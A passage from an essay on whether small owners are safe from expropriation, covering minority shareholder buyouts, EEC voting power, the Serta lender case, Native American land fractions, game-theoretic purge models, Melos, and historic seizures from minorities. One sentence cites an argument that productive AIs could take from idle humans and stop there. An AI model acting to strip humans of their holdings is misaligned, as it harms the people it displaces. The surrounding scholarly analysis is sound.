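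If the outsiders' combined share of a German company falls from 6% to 4%, the diversion model with *k* at 5 predicts that the controller will divert 0.8% of the profit instead of 1.2%. But the outsiders also lose their right to remain owners, so they can lose their whole holding. Whether that leaves them poorer depends on the price they are paid.

The controller has an advantage in setting that price because it knows the company's prospects better than the outsiders do and can act when the shares are cheap. Germany's Constitutional Court has required full compensation since the 1960s, and in 1999 it ruled that compensation should not normally fall below the stock market price. Former shareholders commonly ask a court to review the payment. If the court raises it, even those who never sued receive the increase, which helps people whose claims are too small to pursue separately.

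German reviews have often ended in a higher payment, which suggests that controllers' first offers tend to be low. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company may agree to pay more just to end a case that can take many years. Former shareholders also risk little by asking for more, so they would sue over some fair prices.

Britain also gives small shareholders the reverse right, to force a bidder that has crossed the 90% level to buy their shares. Without this right, they could be left in a company they couldn't influence, holding shares that nobody else wanted.

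### Votes that never decide anything

Small owners sometimes rely on their votes to stop a taking, but a share of the votes can give them much less power than its size suggests. In the 1960s, the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularized a way to measure a voter's power by counting the combinations of other voters in which that voter's choice would change the result.

In 1958, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the new European Economic Community. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Where the treaty allowed majority voting, a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

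Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes. For each country, there were 32 ways the other five could divide for and against a proposal. France's vote was decisive in 10 of these cases, Belgium's in 6 and Luxembourg's in none, even though Luxembourg had 5.9% of the votes, far more than its share of the population. If the Council had required 13 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg would have been decisive in 4 cases.

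In 1973 Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community, and the members changed the voting weights. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell to 3.4% (2 of 58), but it could now be decisive, because a proposal needed 41 votes and the four largest countries had 40 between them.

If two shareholders each own 49% of a company and a third owns 2%, any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal voting power. If one of the large shareholders then buys 2% from the other, it has a majority on its own, with 51%. The small shareholder still owns 2% but no longer has any influence, and neither does the one left with 47%.

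An owner with no voting power may still be safe. Luxembourg had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity. For proposals that didn't come from the Commission, the required 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could be decisive when only the three largest members were in favor. Its partners also had little wish to take anything from it. Voting power measures whether an owner's vote could help block a taking, which matters only if someone proposes one and nothing else prevents it.

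### A majority of lenders against the rest

The mattress company Serta Simmons Bedding shows how a contract can protect a minority and still leave a majority a way around that protection. In 2016 Serta borrowed $1.95 billion from a group of lenders who had the first claim on its property if it failed to repay. Their agreement required Serta to share payments among them in proportion to what it owed each one. The appeals court ruling *In re Serta Simmons Bedding, L.L.C.* (5th Cir. 2024) notes that lenders often call this equal treatment a "sacred right". A bare majority of the lenders could change most of the agreement, but changing this part required the consent of every affected lender.

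However, Serta could buy back loans without treating lenders equally if it held an auction open to all of them or made "open market purchases", a term the agreement didn't define.

By 2020 Serta was in trouble, and lenders with a bare majority of its loans agreed to lend it another $200 million and exchange $992 million of their old loans for $734 million of new ones. Both kinds of new loan ranked ahead of the old loans, so these lenders accepted a smaller claim in return for higher priority for repayment. The lenders who were left out owned $895 million of the old loans, or about 47%. Their loans traded at roughly 42 cents on the dollar before the announcement and at 25 cents on the day the deal closed.

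Serta called the exchange an open market purchase. A bankruptcy judge agreed in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit reversed on December 31, 2024. Restructuring GlobalView's *US Fifth Circuit Puts Serta Simmons Uptier Transaction to Bed* (2025) explains that the appeals court defined an open market as a specific market in which various buyers and sellers can generally take part. For these loans, that was the market where investors already traded. Serta had instead negotiated privately with lenders it chose.

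The case then returned to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, where a different judge heard it. *Serta Simmons Bedding LLC v. AG Centre Street Partnership* (2026) held that the favored lenders had broken the agreement by failing to share what they received. The lenders together had owned $1.887 billion of the old loans, so each should have received about 39 cents per dollar of loans from the $734 million. Instead, the favored lenders received 74 cents and the others received nothing.

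The agreement required a favored lender to buy part of the other lenders' loans for cash at face value. The judge therefore compared two outcomes, pricing the old loans at 25 cents on the dollar in both. If the favored lenders had paid, the others would have had $348 million in cash and loans worth $137 million. In fact they had only their loans, worth $224 million. The difference was $261 million, with some adjustments still to come. Six years of interest at New York's 9% rate increases that by more than half. Law360's *Invesco Funds Settle In Serta Uptier Ch. 11 Appeal* put the debt to the excluded lenders at $400 million and reported that funds managed by Invesco had reached a confidential settlement, which ended the appeals.

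The excluded lenders included the investment firms Apollo and Angelo Gordon, which had themselves proposed a deal that would have put their own new loans ahead of everyone else's. They lost because the other group held just over half the loans. Under the 50% threshold, a 47% stake could not block the amendment any more than a 1% stake could.

A larger minority is also more profitable to exclude. If the favored lenders had gained everything the others lost from the 17-cent fall, they would have made about 15 cents per dollar of their old loans. Excluding a minority of 10% would have made them less than 2 cents per dollar. As in the diversion model, there is little to take from a small minority. But a small minority would also have found it harder to afford six years of lawyers.

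The appeals court, as quoted by Octus, observed that more loan agreements now contain terms that block these deals, and that exceptions for open market purchases "will often not justify" such deals. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out in *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* that the ruling binds only courts in that circuit. Elsewhere, minority lenders depend on the wording of their own agreements and on how other courts read them.

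### Two percent of a tract

In the next case, the government wanted to abolish holdings because they were so small. From the late 1880s, Congress divided many Native American reservations into plots for individual owners. It wanted Native Americans to assimilate, and white settlers wanted the leftover land. Under an 1889 act, each male head of a Sioux household received 320 acres and most other people received 160. To protect the owners from settlers, the government held the plots in trust, and heirs often couldn't sell or divide them.

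Ownership therefore became more divided with each generation. If every owner leaves equal shares to four children, a great-grandchild of the first owner has 1/64 of the plot, or 1.6%. By 1960, about half of the 12 million acres in such plots had more than one owner, and over 3 million had more than six.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Irving* (1987) describes an extreme example, a plot in the Dakotas called Tract 1305. It covered 40 acres, was worth $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year. It had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year. The largest owner received $82.85, and the smallest was due one cent every 177 years. Administering the tract cost an estimated $17,560 a year, more than twice what the land was worth.

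Looking after the holdings cost about $40 a year for each owner, while the average owner's income was about $2.50. In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, the gain from taking a holding can therefore include the money saved by no longer having to look after it. These fractions attracted attention because they were so small, whereas optimists expect the strong to ignore a holding too small to be worth seizing.

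Under a rule Congress made in 1983, a dead owner's share of a tract would go to the tribe instead of the owner's heirs, without compensation, if the share was 2% or less of the tract and had earned under $100 in the previous year. The $100 limit protected few people, because a 2% share could earn that much only if the whole tract earned at least $5,000. The rule took effect the day the president signed it.

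Four members of the Oglala Sioux Tribe died between March and June that year, leaving 41 such fractions. The two in the Irving estate were worth about $100 together. The 26 in another estate were worth about $2,700, and the 13 in the other two estates were worth $1,816. The heirs sued, arguing that the government had taken property without paying for it.

The government had some good arguments. Owners could use, sell or give away their land during their lifetimes. Few had bought their fractions as an investment. The land would go to the tribe, so many of those who lost fractions would also benefit from the fractions the tribe received from others. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that consolidating the land was an important public purpose, and wrote that the Court might have upheld the rule on these considerations alone.

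All nine justices nevertheless agreed that the rule was unconstitutional. O'Connor objected mainly that it abolished nearly all of the owners' right to leave this kind of property to their families, a right that had been part of Anglo-American law since feudal times. The rule applied even when an heir already owned part of the same tract and inheritance would have combined the two fractions. She also argued that a fraction with a tiny income could still be valuable, because the land may contain timber or minerals that have earned nothing yet.

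Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Byron White, preferred a narrower reason. He thought Congress could require owners to combine their fractions or lose them, provided the owners had a reasonable time to act, but these owners had been given only a few months.

Congress had softened the rule in 1984, before the Court ruled. The amendment based the income test on five years instead of one, let people leave a fraction by will to someone who already owned part of the same tract, and let tribes write their own rules. William Youpee, a member of the Sioux and Assiniboine Tribes of Montana's Fort Peck Reservation, died in 1990 and left each of his fractions to a single descendant. The fractions were worth $1,239 in total.

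In *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the amended rule too, by eight votes to one. The rule was still based on income rather than value, and the people allowed to inherit a fraction by will were unlikely to include the owner's children or grandchildren. Justice Stevens dissented because Youpee had had six years to learn about the law and avoid its effects.

The two rulings fit the view that rules protect holdings of any size. The justices defended a right to inherit that every American family relies on, even though the sums were small. But they did not hold that small owners could always keep their land. Stevens noted that the government could have bought the fractions or taken them for a public purpose with fair payment, as it took the Senecas' land for the dam.

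Congress later tried gentler methods. Under a 2004 law, a fraction below 5% generally passes to a single heir if the owner leaves no will, which stops it from splitting again. From 2012 the government also used a $1.9 billion fund to buy fractions from owners willing to sell. Both policies are meant to reduce the number of small fractions, but an owner can avoid the first by making a will and the second by refusing to sell.

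### Chance, loss and payment

A smaller share affects the chance of a taking, the fraction lost and the payment in different ways. The diversion model concerns the fraction lost. Where the law is weak, outsiders can expect the controller to take something every year without paying, and their combined share determines how much. A compulsory buyout takes the whole holding, so the outsiders' share affects only the chance of a buyout, which jumps when their share falls to the threshold. Their safety therefore depends mostly on the price they are paid.

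Luxembourg's useless vote is relevant only to the chance of a taking, and only for takings that other countries could have approved by majority vote. In Serta's case, owning less than half the loans exposed lenders to a taking, and the fall in price cost them about two-fifths of their loans' value. Compensation was the weakest part of their protection, because they had to wait six years and win a lawsuit to get it. The rule on Native American land made the loss of a small fraction almost certain when its owner died. It failed in court because it took away, without compensation, the owner's right to leave that fraction to heirs.

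An owner who cares only about money may prefer a buyout. If a controlling shareholder diverts 10% of the profit every year, a minority shareholder's shares are worth about 90% of their full value, so a forced sale at 95% would be a gain. But money can't compensate every owner this way. A shareholder can use it to buy shares in another company, whereas the heirs of a Sioux landowner can buy another piece of the same ancestral land only if its owner is willing to sell.

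## Does taking from one small group alarm the rest?

The judges who sided with the Sioux heirs had no land of their own at stake. Grace and Assadi expect fear to protect the weak where the strong answer to no court, since anyone who helps rob a small group may belong to the next group robbed. This idea has been tested in several economic models with harsh assumptions, where the strong can rob anyone they can outfight or outvote and nobody can make a binding promise to stop.

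### Who the others can safely remove

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin imagined a group, such as a military junta, whose members have different amounts of power. Any part of the group with more than half of its total power can expel the rest. Those expelled lose everything for good, and those who remain divide it all in proportion to their power. The remaining members can then expel some of their own in the same way.

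Before joining a purge, a member therefore has to consider who would be expelled next. A group is stable if no smaller group within it that holds more than half its power would itself be stable. This can be worked out from the smallest groups upward. One person alone is stable. Two people with unequal power are not, because the stronger expels the weaker. Three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are stable. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because they would be expelled next. If several stable smaller groups could each win, the one with the least total power prevails, because its members get the largest shares.

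If a fourth member with a power of 0.9 joins, the other three expel it, because they are stable without it. It can't save itself by finding allies. If it allied with the members with 3 and 4, for example, the member with 4 would outweigh the other two combined (3.9) and could expel them both, so the member with 3 won't agree.

With a power of 1.1, the same member survives and the strongest one goes. The 1.1 and the 3 together now outweigh the 4, so those three are stable, and they have enough power to expel the member with 5. The weakest member's share of the total has risen only from 7.0% to 8.4%. (At exactly 1, the 1 and the 3 together equal the 4. The paper's main results exclude such ties, but under a strict more-than-half rule the member with 5 would go there too.)

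With powers of 2, 4, 8 and 13, by contrast, all four members survive. If the member with 2 were expelled, the member with 13 would outweigh the other two, who have 12 combined. The member with 13 would also outweigh the other two if the member with 4 or 8 were expelled. If the member with 13 were expelled, the member with 8 would outweigh the other two, who have 6 combined. Any purge would leave one member able to expel the others, so those others won't help with it.

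The weakest member would be safe here with a power of 1.1, or 4.2% of the total, although the others expelled a member with 7.0% in the earlier example. A weak party is safe when removing it would endanger others who can prevent the removal. If the weakest member's power fell below 1, the member with 13 would outweigh everyone else combined and could take everything. The members with 4 and 8 would therefore have a selfish reason to keep the weakest member from getting weaker.

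A party with negligible power gets no such protection. A newcomer may be too weak to change which parts of a group can defeat which others, just as Luxembourg's vote in the 1958 Council could never change a decision. Such a newcomer is expelled whether or not the original group was stable. If the group was stable, it can expel the newcomer and be as stable as before. If it wasn't, some stable part of it can expel the newcomer along with others.

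Even a group that matters collectively may lose members one at a time. If seven people with 0.3 each replaced the member with 2, the members with 4 and 8 would need only four of them to outweigh the member with 13, so the others could safely expel three. All seven would be safe only if they could bind themselves to act as one.

The model leaves out what the other members would lose by carrying out a purge. Expelling the member with a power of 0.9 gains them 7% of everything, so they would leave that member alone if they lost more than that in the purge. A member with negligible power could also survive because the gain from expelling it was smaller than the losses, not because anyone feared being next.

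### When a robbery will stop at one victim

Acemoglu and his colleagues gave each member a fixed amount of power. In James Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006), power can depend on wealth, so robbers may grow stronger with each robbery. In Jordan's model, any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost and with no risk of failure.

Suppose a coalition's power equals its wealth, and three people own 50, 25 and 25. The richest could rob either of the others, but would then own 75 and could rob the third person too. If the third person expects this, they help the victim now, and the two together match the richest person's 50.

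If the three own 50, 30 and 20 instead, the person with 30 can rob the person with 20. That leaves two people with 50 each, and neither can rob the other. Everyone can see that the robbery will end there, so the person who already had 50 has no selfish reason to intervene, and the smallest owner loses everything.

### A protective group with limited room

In models where people vote instead of fighting, small owners can do better. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) describes five players who divide ten units of wealth by majority vote and can redivide them in every later round. Four players start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The fifth starts with nothing, but it makes all the proposals and can veto any change.

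This fifth player needs two more votes to pass a proposal. It could propose taking everything from the owners of 3 and 4 and nothing from the owners of 1 and 2. If there were only one vote, the owners of 1 and 2 would have no reason to object. But the fifth player would then have 7 units, and in the next round it could take the remaining 3 with the votes of the two players it had ruined, who would have nothing left to lose. The owners of 1 and 2 foresee this, so they defend the two richer players.

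Any three of the four ordinary players can block the player with the veto, so they don't need to protect the fourth. In every stable outcome, three ordinary players own equal amounts and the fourth owns nothing. In one such outcome, the ordinary players own 3, 3, 3 and 0, and the player with the veto owns 1. The player who started with 4 has lost everything, while the player who started with 1 now has 3. The poorest player gains in all the outcomes that Diermeier and colleagues list for this starting point, because its vote counts as much as anyone's despite its low starting share.

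Giving one member of the protective group extra security can break up the group. Suppose one of the players with 3 also gets a veto. That player no longer needs the other two for protection, and can join the first veto player in taking the other two's units, with the vote of the player who has nothing. The two veto players might end up dividing all ten units, or the new one might have 4, the old one 3, and the remaining three players 1 each. Special legal protection for a minority's leading families could therefore leave its poorer members with fewer defenders.

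Both kinds of model support a limited version of Assadi's argument. Fear of the next taking can make selfish people protect others, but only as many as they need for their own safety. Filan's objection, that productive AIs could take from idle humans and stop there, describes a group that is stable without its weakest members. The models also assume that everyone can work out what will happen several rounds ahead. People who can't may help ruin someone whose survival protected them, or defend someone they could have safely abandoned.

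### A concession that others are watching

Fear of setting a precedent can also make a strong agent harsher toward the weak. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain with stores in many towns, where local rivals may open one town at a time. In each town, the chain can share the trade with the rival or start a price war that hurts both.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets out the payoffs for a chain store and its potential rival in each town. With numbers that fit the paper's assumptions, the chain earns 2 if the rival stays out, 0 if the chain shares the trade and −1 if it fights. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 if the chain shares and −0.5 if it fights. Sharing earns the chain more than fighting in any one town, but it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

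Selten showed that this plan fails if everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is too. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting in the second-to-last town achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain shares the market in all of them. Selten thought people wouldn't behave like this, and looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning.

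Kreps and Wilson found that a little doubt restores the threat. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain prefers fighting, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight, because sharing once would reveal that it doesn't. With these payoffs, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain prefers fighting is greater than (1/2)^*n*, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own.

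At a 10% chance, every rival stays out until three towns remain, because 10% is more than (1/2)⁴, which is 6.25%, but less than (1/2)³, which is 12.5%. At a chance of one in a thousand, rivals would still stay out until nine towns remain. In a chain of 100 stores with the 10% chance, an ordinary owner who shared the first town would save 1 but give up about 190 in future profits.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They found that a reputation is worth more when its owner expects to use it often and cares more about later profits. They suggest that Procter & Gamble may have kept its Folger's coffee out of New York City partly because of fierce price wars over the brand in eastern American towns.

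A government may likewise refuse a small group something it could easily afford to give. In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, leaving a holding alone costs the dominant agent only the holding. If leaving it alone also encourages others to make claims, then an agent that is sure to succeed takes when

*G* + *r* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is everything else that others might claim and *r* is the extra chance of losing it. Suppose the small group's land is worth 1, keeping it from them would cost 10, and other groups might claim land worth 100. The agent refuses if *r* is above 9%. If the small group's land were worth only 0.1, the figure would be 9.9%. Shrinking the holding to a tenth of its value makes almost no difference, because the agent is mainly protecting other land.

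### The Athenians at Melos

Thucydides gives the classic example in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had stayed out of Athens's empire, and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. The Melians offered to remain neutral and friendly. The Athenians answered that their subjects would see this friendship as proof of weakness and assume that any island still independent had survived because Athens was afraid to attack it.

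The Melians replied, much as Assadi argues, that an attack on them would turn every other neutral state into an enemy, because those states would expect to be next. This did not worry the Athenians, who thought that the free states of the mainland would be slow to take precautions and that restless islanders were the greater danger.

Melos refused to submit to Athens but surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 settlers to take over the island. Sparta, whose colonists had founded Melos, sent no help.

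Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence of how Greeks reasoned about such cases than of what anyone said. Athens' treatment of Melos alarmed the Athenians only once they were weak themselves, more than ten years too late to protect the island. According to the historian Xenophon, when Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, the Athenians spent the night in fear of suffering what they had done to the Melians. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but the Spartans spared it, and their commander returned Melos to the surviving Melians.

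### Governments and separatists

The political scientist Barbara Walter applied the chain-store idea to ethnic minorities that want self-rule. A government facing ten such groups has to consider how a concession to one might encourage the other nine, a worry it wouldn't have if there were only one. Walter tested this in *Building Reputation* (2006) with data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had many ethnic groups and when the total value of the land that might later come into dispute was higher. Governments that refused one movement were also less likely to face another.

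Walter's later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, adds laboratory experiments with students and histories of Indonesia and the Philippines. She interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh more as warnings to the country's other minorities than as attempts to keep the two territories.

This would help explain why states often fight long and expensive wars to keep territory of little value, a puzzle that Griffiths (2017) describes in *Who Counts?*. But land can also matter to national identity or defense, and a government that cared about either would fight for it even if nobody else were watching.

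Later researchers have challenged Walter's findings. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel built a larger data set, *SDM*, because earlier ones tended to select certain kinds of movement. They found no support for the claim that governments refuse concessions because they expect more challengers. The political scientist Erika Forsberg examined the other half of the argument and found that after the Cold War, ethnic groups were no more likely to rebel when others nearby had won concessions.

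Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, think a narrower version of the theory holds. They studied ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. After a government granted autonomy to a group that had fought for it, other groups were more likely to start territorial civil wars. Autonomy granted in peacetime had no such effect. The groups that rebelled had neither autonomy nor a place in the national government.

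In India in the 1950s, Nehru's government gave in to largely peaceful movements for new states based on language. More groups made similar demands, but no organized armed conflict followed. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the northeast. In 1989 a rebel leader of the Bodo people said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

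If Bormann and Savun are right, governments have less reason to fear conceding to a weak, peaceful group than the chain-store model implies. Other groups learn from the concession that asking works, which is less harmful to the government than their learning that rebellion works. But refusing such a group also does the government little harm. The *C* in the condition above may be close to zero, and then even a slight fear of encouraging others is enough for the government to refuse.

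### Which effect should win

Precedent should protect a small group when the people watching could be victims themselves and the strong agent needs something from them, such as investment, taxes or an alliance. It should work against the group when those watching want to make demands of their own, because taking from the group may deter them. The same agent often faces both audiences. For example, a government that seizes one minority's farms may frighten foreign investors while discouraging other minorities from claiming land.

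*C* already includes the alarm caused by a taking. Let *G* be 1 and the effort of taking 2, and suppose the agent expects to lose 5 to claims that leaving the holding alone would encourage. If it would lose 10 by alarming others, it compares 6 (1 + 5) with 12 (2 + 10) and leaves the holding alone. If it would lose only 1 from the alarm, it compares 6 with 3 and takes the holding. Neither decision changes if *G* shrinks almost to nothing. Whether the agent takes a very small holding may therefore depend almost entirely on what others would conclude from its loss or survival, if they notice at all.

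Leaving a small group alone looks more like a concession when the group seems to be asking for a change. The Melians were already independent and wanted only to stay so, but the Athenians thought that tolerating them would look like giving way. A written treaty or an old boundary helps because the strong can respect it without appearing to reward a demand. Major powers have had a similar understanding about borders since the 1950s, according to *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*. Each expects that if it changes borders by force, others may do the same and leave it worse off. This gives weak states some protection, though the island seizures Altman describes suggest that it doesn't extend to small losses.

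A better test would follow one government over time. Comparing countries that have one minority with countries that have many can't settle the question, because those countries differ in other ways too. A government protecting its reputation should refuse early challengers and make better offers as fewer potential challengers remain, as the chain does in the last few towns. It should also concede more in secret than in public. A government that fights just as hard for its last province, or refuses even a secret deal, probably wants the land itself.

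Researchers could learn more about how other groups respond by studying concessions that a government didn't choose to make. Governments tend to give way when they expect little trouble to follow, so the concessions they choose will look safer than concessions in general. If a court ordered a government to return one group's land, researchers could see whether other groups then made more claims, and whether they went to court or took up arms.

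Land prices could show who is alarmed by a taking. After a government seizes one minority's land, the price of land owned by similar minorities should fall if buyers expect them to be next. For Assadi's argument to hold, the price of the majority's land must fall too. If only the minorities' land loses value, the taking has not alarmed the people with the power to stop the next one.

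## When governments took the property of small minorities

In 1972 Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave and took almost everything they owned. Few other Ugandans had reason to fear being next, because Amin chose his victims by ancestry. Asians made up less than 1% of the population but owned a far larger share of the wealth. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) cites a report that they owned 90% of Uganda's businesses and paid 90% of its taxes. The figure for businesses presumably leaves out the small farms and market stalls from which most Ugandans made a living.

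Most of the best-known expropriations of minorities hit groups like this one, with few members and a good deal of property. These cases fit Caplan's and Zvi's warnings about weak owners with large holdings better than they fit the case of a negligible holding. Of the four groups in the table, Japanese Americans came closest to owning a negligible share.

| | England's Jews, 1290 | German Jews, from 1933 | Japanese Americans, 1942 | Ugandan Asians, 1972 |
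|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | About 0.1% | Under 1% |
| Economic position | Once rich lenders, much poorer by 1290 | 15.8% of senior posts in listed firms | Little of the nation's wealth, but a third or more of California's commercial vegetables | A reported 90% of businesses |
| Who gained | The king and indebted landowners | The state, buyers of cheap firms, rival managers | Rival growers, buyers of cheap land and equipment | Soldiers, officials and other supporters of Amin |
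| Cost to the taker | Tax revenue, by then small | A fall in share values equal to 1.8% of a year's national product | Ten camps to build and run, lost farm output | Damage to trade and industry |
| Later repayment | None | Partial restitution and compensation after 1945 | About $37 million from 1948, then $20,000 per survivor from 1988 | Some property returned, mostly in the 1990s |

### Local rivals and a king's bargain

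The United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast in 1942, officially because it feared spying and sabotage. Their property was a trivial part of the national economy, but it mattered to the farmers who competed with them. Suppose a minority grows a third of the vegetables in a valley. If it leaves and the other growers take over its customers, their sales rise by half, even if the valley produces only a ten-thousandth of the nation's income. The secretary of a white growers' association in Salinas told the Saturday Evening Post that his members "might as well be honest" and admit they wanted the Japanese gone for selfish reasons.

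Many mainland families had only about a week to sell or store their belongings, so their neighbors could buy tractors, cars and leases for very little. Hawaii was much closer to the fighting, and more than a third of its people were of Japanese descent. The army interned fewer than 2,000 of these nearly 160,000 people, partly because the islands' economy depended on them. Hawaii was also under martial law, which gave the army other ways to control those it did not intern. Still, during the same war and under the same government, people of Japanese descent were much safer where they made up a larger share of the local population.

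Edward I of England gained more from other people's dislike of the Jews than from the Jews' property. English kings had long protected Jewish moneylenders so they could tax them. According to *Confiscation by the Ruler*, a ruler who leaves lending to others has less reason to seize their loans, because he would lose the tax on them. The Crown took the profits through a special office, the Exchequer of the Jewry, until the arrangement collapsed in the later thirteenth century (Koyama 2010, *The political economy of expulsion*). In 1275 Edward banned Jews from lending for a living. By 1290 perhaps as few as 2,000 remained in England, according to *Edict of expulsion*, and they had little left to tax.

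Edward then needed Parliament's consent for a new tax, and he agreed to expel the Jews in return, according to The National Archives' *Jews in England 1290*. The tax came to £116,000, which the University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* describes as the largest single tax of the Middle Ages. The loans he seized from the Jews were worth only £20,000, and his officials apparently made no systematic attempt to collect them.

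*G* in the condition *q* × *G* > *C* therefore includes whatever third parties will give the taker in return, which needn't shrink when the holding does. The English case also supports the pessimists in another way. The king had protected the Jews because they paid him taxes, so as they became poorer he had less to lose by expelling them, even though he also had less to gain by robbing them.

Amin used the Asians' property to reward supporters. His government gave away more than 5,600 firms, farms and estates, nearly all to individuals, many of whom had never run a business. Manufacturing output had fallen by about two-thirds by 1979, though Amin's general misrule and a war with Tanzania caused some of the decline. Uganda as a whole lost heavily, but a soldier who received a shop may well have gained.

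When governments compensated owners at all, they did so late and only in part. Japanese Americans filed claims for $148 million under a 1948 law and received about a quarter of that. In 1988 Congress voted $20,000 for each survivor, equivalent to about $2,100 in 1942 at 5% interest, and nothing for those who had already died. Uganda passed a law in 1982 that let Asians reclaim property, but most returns did not happen until the 1990s, when the government wanted foreign investment.

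### What Germany lost by dismissing Jewish managers

Huber and colleagues found that people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of the senior management posts at the 655 companies on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932. They included anyone with a Jewish grandparent, as many early Nazi measures did, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the Jewish share of the population, which was 0.8%. Although no law before 1938 explicitly forced private firms to dismiss Jewish employees, about a third of the managers of Jewish origin had gone by the end of 1933, and practically all of them by 1938. Some emigrated, and others lost their posts because non-Jewish colleagues saw a chance to advance their own careers.

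Jewish owners lost their property as well as their jobs. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024), a paper about AI companies' use of copyrighted work, notes that the Nazi government forced Jews to sell property at greatly reduced prices and began seizing it outright in 1938.

To measure how the dismissals affected firms, Huber and colleagues compared firms that employed many Jewish managers in 1932 with firms that employed few or none, before and after the Nazis took power. They used the 1932 figures because a failing company might dismiss managers for other reasons. The average firm with Jewish managers lost 22% of its senior managers. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to firms without Jewish managers, and hadn't recovered by 1943. Its dividends fell by about 7.5%, and its return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points.

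Share prices fell only where the Jewish managers had made up a large share of the firm's university-educated managers or had held a large share of its connections to other companies. The effect also appeared among firms that the Nazi government favored, so official hostility probably doesn't explain it. Together, the firms listed in Berlin lost market value equal to about 1.8% of Germany's annual gross national product.

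By contrast, the share prices of firms that the public regarded as Jewish fell only after 1935 and had recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over all of the firms. New owners could take over a factory intact, but they could not acquire a dismissed banker's education or friendships.

The losses didn't protect the managers because, as in the Cherokee removal, the people who pushed them out bore little of the cost. A deputy who took over his chairman's post could gain even if the firm lost heavily, unless he owned many of its shares.

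If Assadi is right, other owners should have become alarmed. Huber and colleagues found no statistically significant effects on firms without Jewish managers in the same regions and industries. But because they compared firms with one another, they would have missed any alarm that lowered all German share prices equally.

### Bad harvests, competitors and creditors

Economists have also looked for patterns across large sets of recorded persecutions. Their data mostly cover killings, riots and expulsions rather than the value of what the victims lost, so the data provide only indirect evidence about property.

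In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), Anderson, Johnson and Koyama compared records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with estimates of local temperature from April to September, because cold summers ruined harvests. A Jewish community normally had about a 2% chance of being persecuted in a five-year period. The chance rose to between 3% and 3.5% after five years that were colder by about a third of a degree Celsius. Over a century, a 2% risk every five years gives a 33% chance of at least one persecution, and a 3.5% risk gives a 51% chance.

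The effect was strongest in weak states and on poor soil. Anderson and his colleagues think that rulers wanted to protect a group they could tax, but couldn't always protect them when hungry people rebelled. In 1320, after several terrible harvests, a popular movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked Jews across southern France. The king protected them where he could, but mobs massacred them in places where his authority was weak. VoxEU's summary of an earlier version of the study reports no discernible effect of weather on expulsions after 1600.

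A cold summer didn't make Jews weaker or richer, so the extra danger seems to have come from their neighbors' desperation and the ruler's weakness. But the study can't fully separate these causes from the effect of relative wealth, because the Jews' share of local wealth may have risen when farmers became poorer.

Usefulness could protect a minority even in a disaster. During the Black Death, cities that lost more of their people were less likely to persecute Jews, according to *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, perhaps because the survivors had more need of the services that Jews provided.

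Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, studied what happened when a minority's services became easier to replace. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, which left much of the business to Jews. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants could lend more freely. Becker and Pascali compared nearly 1,300 German cities over the two centuries before and the two centuries after. Relative to Catholic cities, those that became Protestant grew 5.2 percentage points more likely to kill or expel Jews in a given century. The average likelihood across all cities and centuries was 13%.

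Almost all of this change occurred in cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation. This makes Martin Luther's own attacks on Jews a less obvious explanation, since he wanted to expel all Jews, whatever their work. Jews seem to have been in more danger once Christian lenders could replace them and stood to gain from their departure.

Other contributions are harder to replace. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Jha argues that trade protects a minority over the long term only if the majority can neither seize nor copy what the minority provides, and if both groups share the gains. Muslim merchants in medieval India met these conditions. The pilgrimage routes to Mecca gave them contacts across the Indian Ocean, which a Hindu rival could not take by stealing their goods. Any Muslim could enter the trade fairly easily, and competition among the merchants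 passed some of the gains on to Hindus.

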